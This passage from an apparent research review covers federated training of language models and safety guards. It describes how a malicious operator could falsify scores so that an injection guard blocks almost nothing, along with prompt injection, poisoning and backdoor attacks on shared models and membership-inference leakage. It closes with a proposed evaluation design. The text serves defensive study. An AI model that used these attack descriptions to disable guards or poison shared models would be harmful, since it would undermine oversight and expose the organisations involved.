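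Yu and colleagues did not test malicious operators, and their method for setting the threshold would be easy to attack. Each operator reports the scores and labels of some of its runs, and the server chooses a threshold that flags at most 10% of the harmless ones. One of four equal operators could falsely report that all its harmless runs scored close to 1. The server would then have to set the threshold above those scores, and the guard would block almost nothing. Robust aggregation of the model updates would not prevent this, because operators report the scores separately from the updates.

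### Prompt injection in military federations

Allied armed forces might also want to train a shared language model without giving one another their secrets. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, describe four risks of doing so:

- A member or intruder questions the shared model repeatedly to extract secrets, such as the locations of missiles.
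- A free rider uses the model but withholds its own data.
- A saboteur introduces subtle errors in how the model reasons about missions or equipment.
- A member spreads misinformation through false training data or altered weights.

The technical proposal is a continuous war game in which "red team" language models attack the shared model, "blue team" models develop defences, and military experts review the results. Other models then monitor the system in use and refer serious problems to people. The policy proposal works in a similar way. Experts set the security requirements, language models draft rules and look for gaps in them, and an oversight committee approves the final version.

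The paper is a perspective piece. Lee and colleagues did not build the system, attack a model or measure a defence, so they offer no experimental evidence for the risks or the remedies. They also use "prompt injection" for several different problems. They define it as interference with a model after deployment, but they also use the term for false training data, which is poisoning, and for withholding data, which is not an attack on the model. Even a perfect injection filter would solve neither of those problems. The war game most closely resembles the automated attack-and-retrain loops that Google and OpenAI already use, but a coalition would also have to decide which member may see the successful attacks, because anyone who reviews an attack that extracts a secret also sees the secret.

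### Adversarial training inside a federation

A federation can also make the language model itself more robust. *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) combines federated LoRA fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model with encrypted updates, a defence against malicious clients and adversarial training. Clients do the adversarial training on their own texts by altering the embeddings.

On AdvGLUE, a collection of language tasks with deliberately misleading wording, ordinary federated training scored 63.7%. Adding adversarial training raised the score to 74.2%, and the full system reached 77.3%. With 20% malicious clients, a backdoor succeeded in 6.8% of attempts, down from 91.3%.

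In this design, clients send only +1 or −1 for each weight, which could ease the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them. The median of such values is the sign of their sum. If five clients send +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1, the sum is 3 and the median is +1. A server could therefore compute the median from the sum without seeing any single update, although clients would still have to prove that they had not encrypted −20 instead of −1.

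The evidence for the whole system is weak. The test of "harmful content" uses CIC-IDS2017, a dataset for detecting network intrusions, and the measure of leakage was designed for images. There are no results for jailbreaks or prompt injections. Mohammad and Bayazıt claim that the defences strengthen one another, for example that adversarial training reduces false statements. But in their own test of the components, the rate of false statements was 20.5% both with and without it.

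Safety training in a federation can also fail without an attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) warns that training small models on clients' unfiltered text, such as emotional everyday e-mails, can undo the models' earlier safety training. It proposes filtering the text on each device. Attacks are also possible when collaborators exchange text instead of weights. *CPInj* (2026) describes attackers who plant injections in suggestions for improving a shared prompt.

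### How privacy and robustness affect each other

Adversarial training can make it easier to identify a model's training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested this on image classifiers in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They measured an attacker's advantage as twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's accuracy was 57.4% against an ordinary model and 75.7% against an adversarially trained one, so its advantage rose from 14.9% to 51.3%. In the worst case, on a collection of faces, the advantage grew 4.5 times.

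Training a model to resist altered images can reveal which images it was trained on, because it learns to resist changes to those images much better than changes to new ones. The CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the model remains confident to infer whether the image was in the training set. Allowing larger changes during training made the model more robust, but it also made the model reveal more about its training data.

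Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on language models. The effect seems most likely in systems such as SafeLM, where clients alter their private texts and train on them again. It may be weaker where the attack examples come from public data, as in SecAlign. Differential privacy can still limit the leakage if the program clips the combined gradient of each text and its altered versions, so that they count as one contribution.

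The closest evidence on language models comes from *One Risk Down, Another Up*, in which Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured how defences against one risk affect others. They tested DPO, the form of preference training that SecAlign uses, but not adversarial training. Training three models with DPO to refuse harmful requests also reduced their leakage of e-mail addresses by 13% to 29%. This suggests that safety and privacy can sometimes improve together.

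Other combinations had the opposite effect. Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to forget harmful knowledge, increased leakage from a Mistral model by 60%, although the results of direct requests for private information did not change. A Llama 2 model trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=8$ failed to refuse 17% more harmful requests than the version without it. Each result comes from a single model. Meng and colleagues tested leakage with the public Enron e-mails, so their results do not show what would happen to a client's own fine-tuning data.

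Privacy noise can also prevent the detector from learning the rare attacks that a federation most wants to learn about. If only one organisation has seen a new kind of injection, a privacy guarantee that covers everything a client contributes limits the effect of that organisation's examples just as it limits a malicious client's backdoor. For example, if a detector trained without that organisation would catch the injection 5% of the time, then at $\varepsilon=1$ its examples can raise this to at most about 13.6%. Protecting individual users instead of whole organisations allows the detector to learn more, because many users' records can contain the same attack.

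Organisations could avoid part of this problem by sharing the attacks openly, since the text of an injection is often not private. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a digitally signed feed of attack signatures that any installation of a filter can download, and reports only one known feed of this kind for language models. Attackers can read an open feed too, and it lacks the ordinary prompts that developers need to keep false alarms down. Federated learning would still be useful for learning from those prompts.

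Differences between clients make rare attacks harder to learn even without noise. Yu and colleagues divided the data so that half of the clients had no unsafe runs. The score on Agent-SafetyBench fell to 0.522 with ordinary averaging and to 0.578 with a penalty that keeps clients' models close to the shared one. A detector trained on pooled data still scored about 0.7.

Another test used a less extreme division in which only 5% of runs were unsafe. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs, the detector caught 22.1% of the unsafe ones. In 1,000 runs, that would mean about 11 correct alarms and up to 95 false ones. Giving the unsafe runs 19 times as much weight to offset their rarity reduced the share caught to 0.9%, because training then depended too heavily on a handful of examples.

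### A fair test of the combination

None of these studies measures robustness, privacy and resistance to malicious clients together on one language model. A fair experiment could fine-tune an open model of about 8 billion parameters as an agent, in a federation of 20 organisations with different attack histories. Including or leaving out each of adversarial training, privacy noise and malicious clients would give eight versions of the model.

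The privacy budget should be fixed in advance, for example at $\varepsilon=4$ per user, and should cover everything that leaves a client, including any scores used to set a threshold. In the versions with malicious clients, three of the 20 clients could try to plant a backdoor or weaken the model's refusals. The server should have access only to sums of updates, so that the defence against these clients has to work under secure aggregation.

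The prompt attackers should include both people and programs. They should know the defence and have the final model's weights, as any client would. Researchers would then measure attack success, ordinary tasks completed and leakage for every version. To measure leakage, they could use the membership attack from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), which needs only two passes through a model per text. The attack works at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which matters because an average accuracy score could hide a serious leak.

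Comparing the versions shows whether the defences interfere with each other. If $L$ is leakage, the interaction between adversarial training and noise is

$$I=(L_{\text{both}}-L_{\text{noise only}})-(L_{\text{adversarial only}}-L_{\text{neither}}).$$

Suppose adversarial training raises the share of training texts an attacker can identify from 10% to 18% without noise, and from 2% to 3% with noise. Then $I$ is 1 − 8 = −7 percentage points, so the noise removes most of the leakage that adversarial training adds. The same calculation with attack success in place of leakage shows whether noise makes adversarial training less effective.

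The experiment would need up to 2.8 million queries, plus the human attackers. Reliably distinguishing an attack success rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 tasks for each of the eight versions, and each task could take up to 800 queries, the limit for the search program that broke most of the twelve defences. Researchers could begin with a small detector instead of a full agent. FGLGuard trains in a few minutes on an ordinary processor, so they could train all eight versions many times and would need a large budget only for the attacks.
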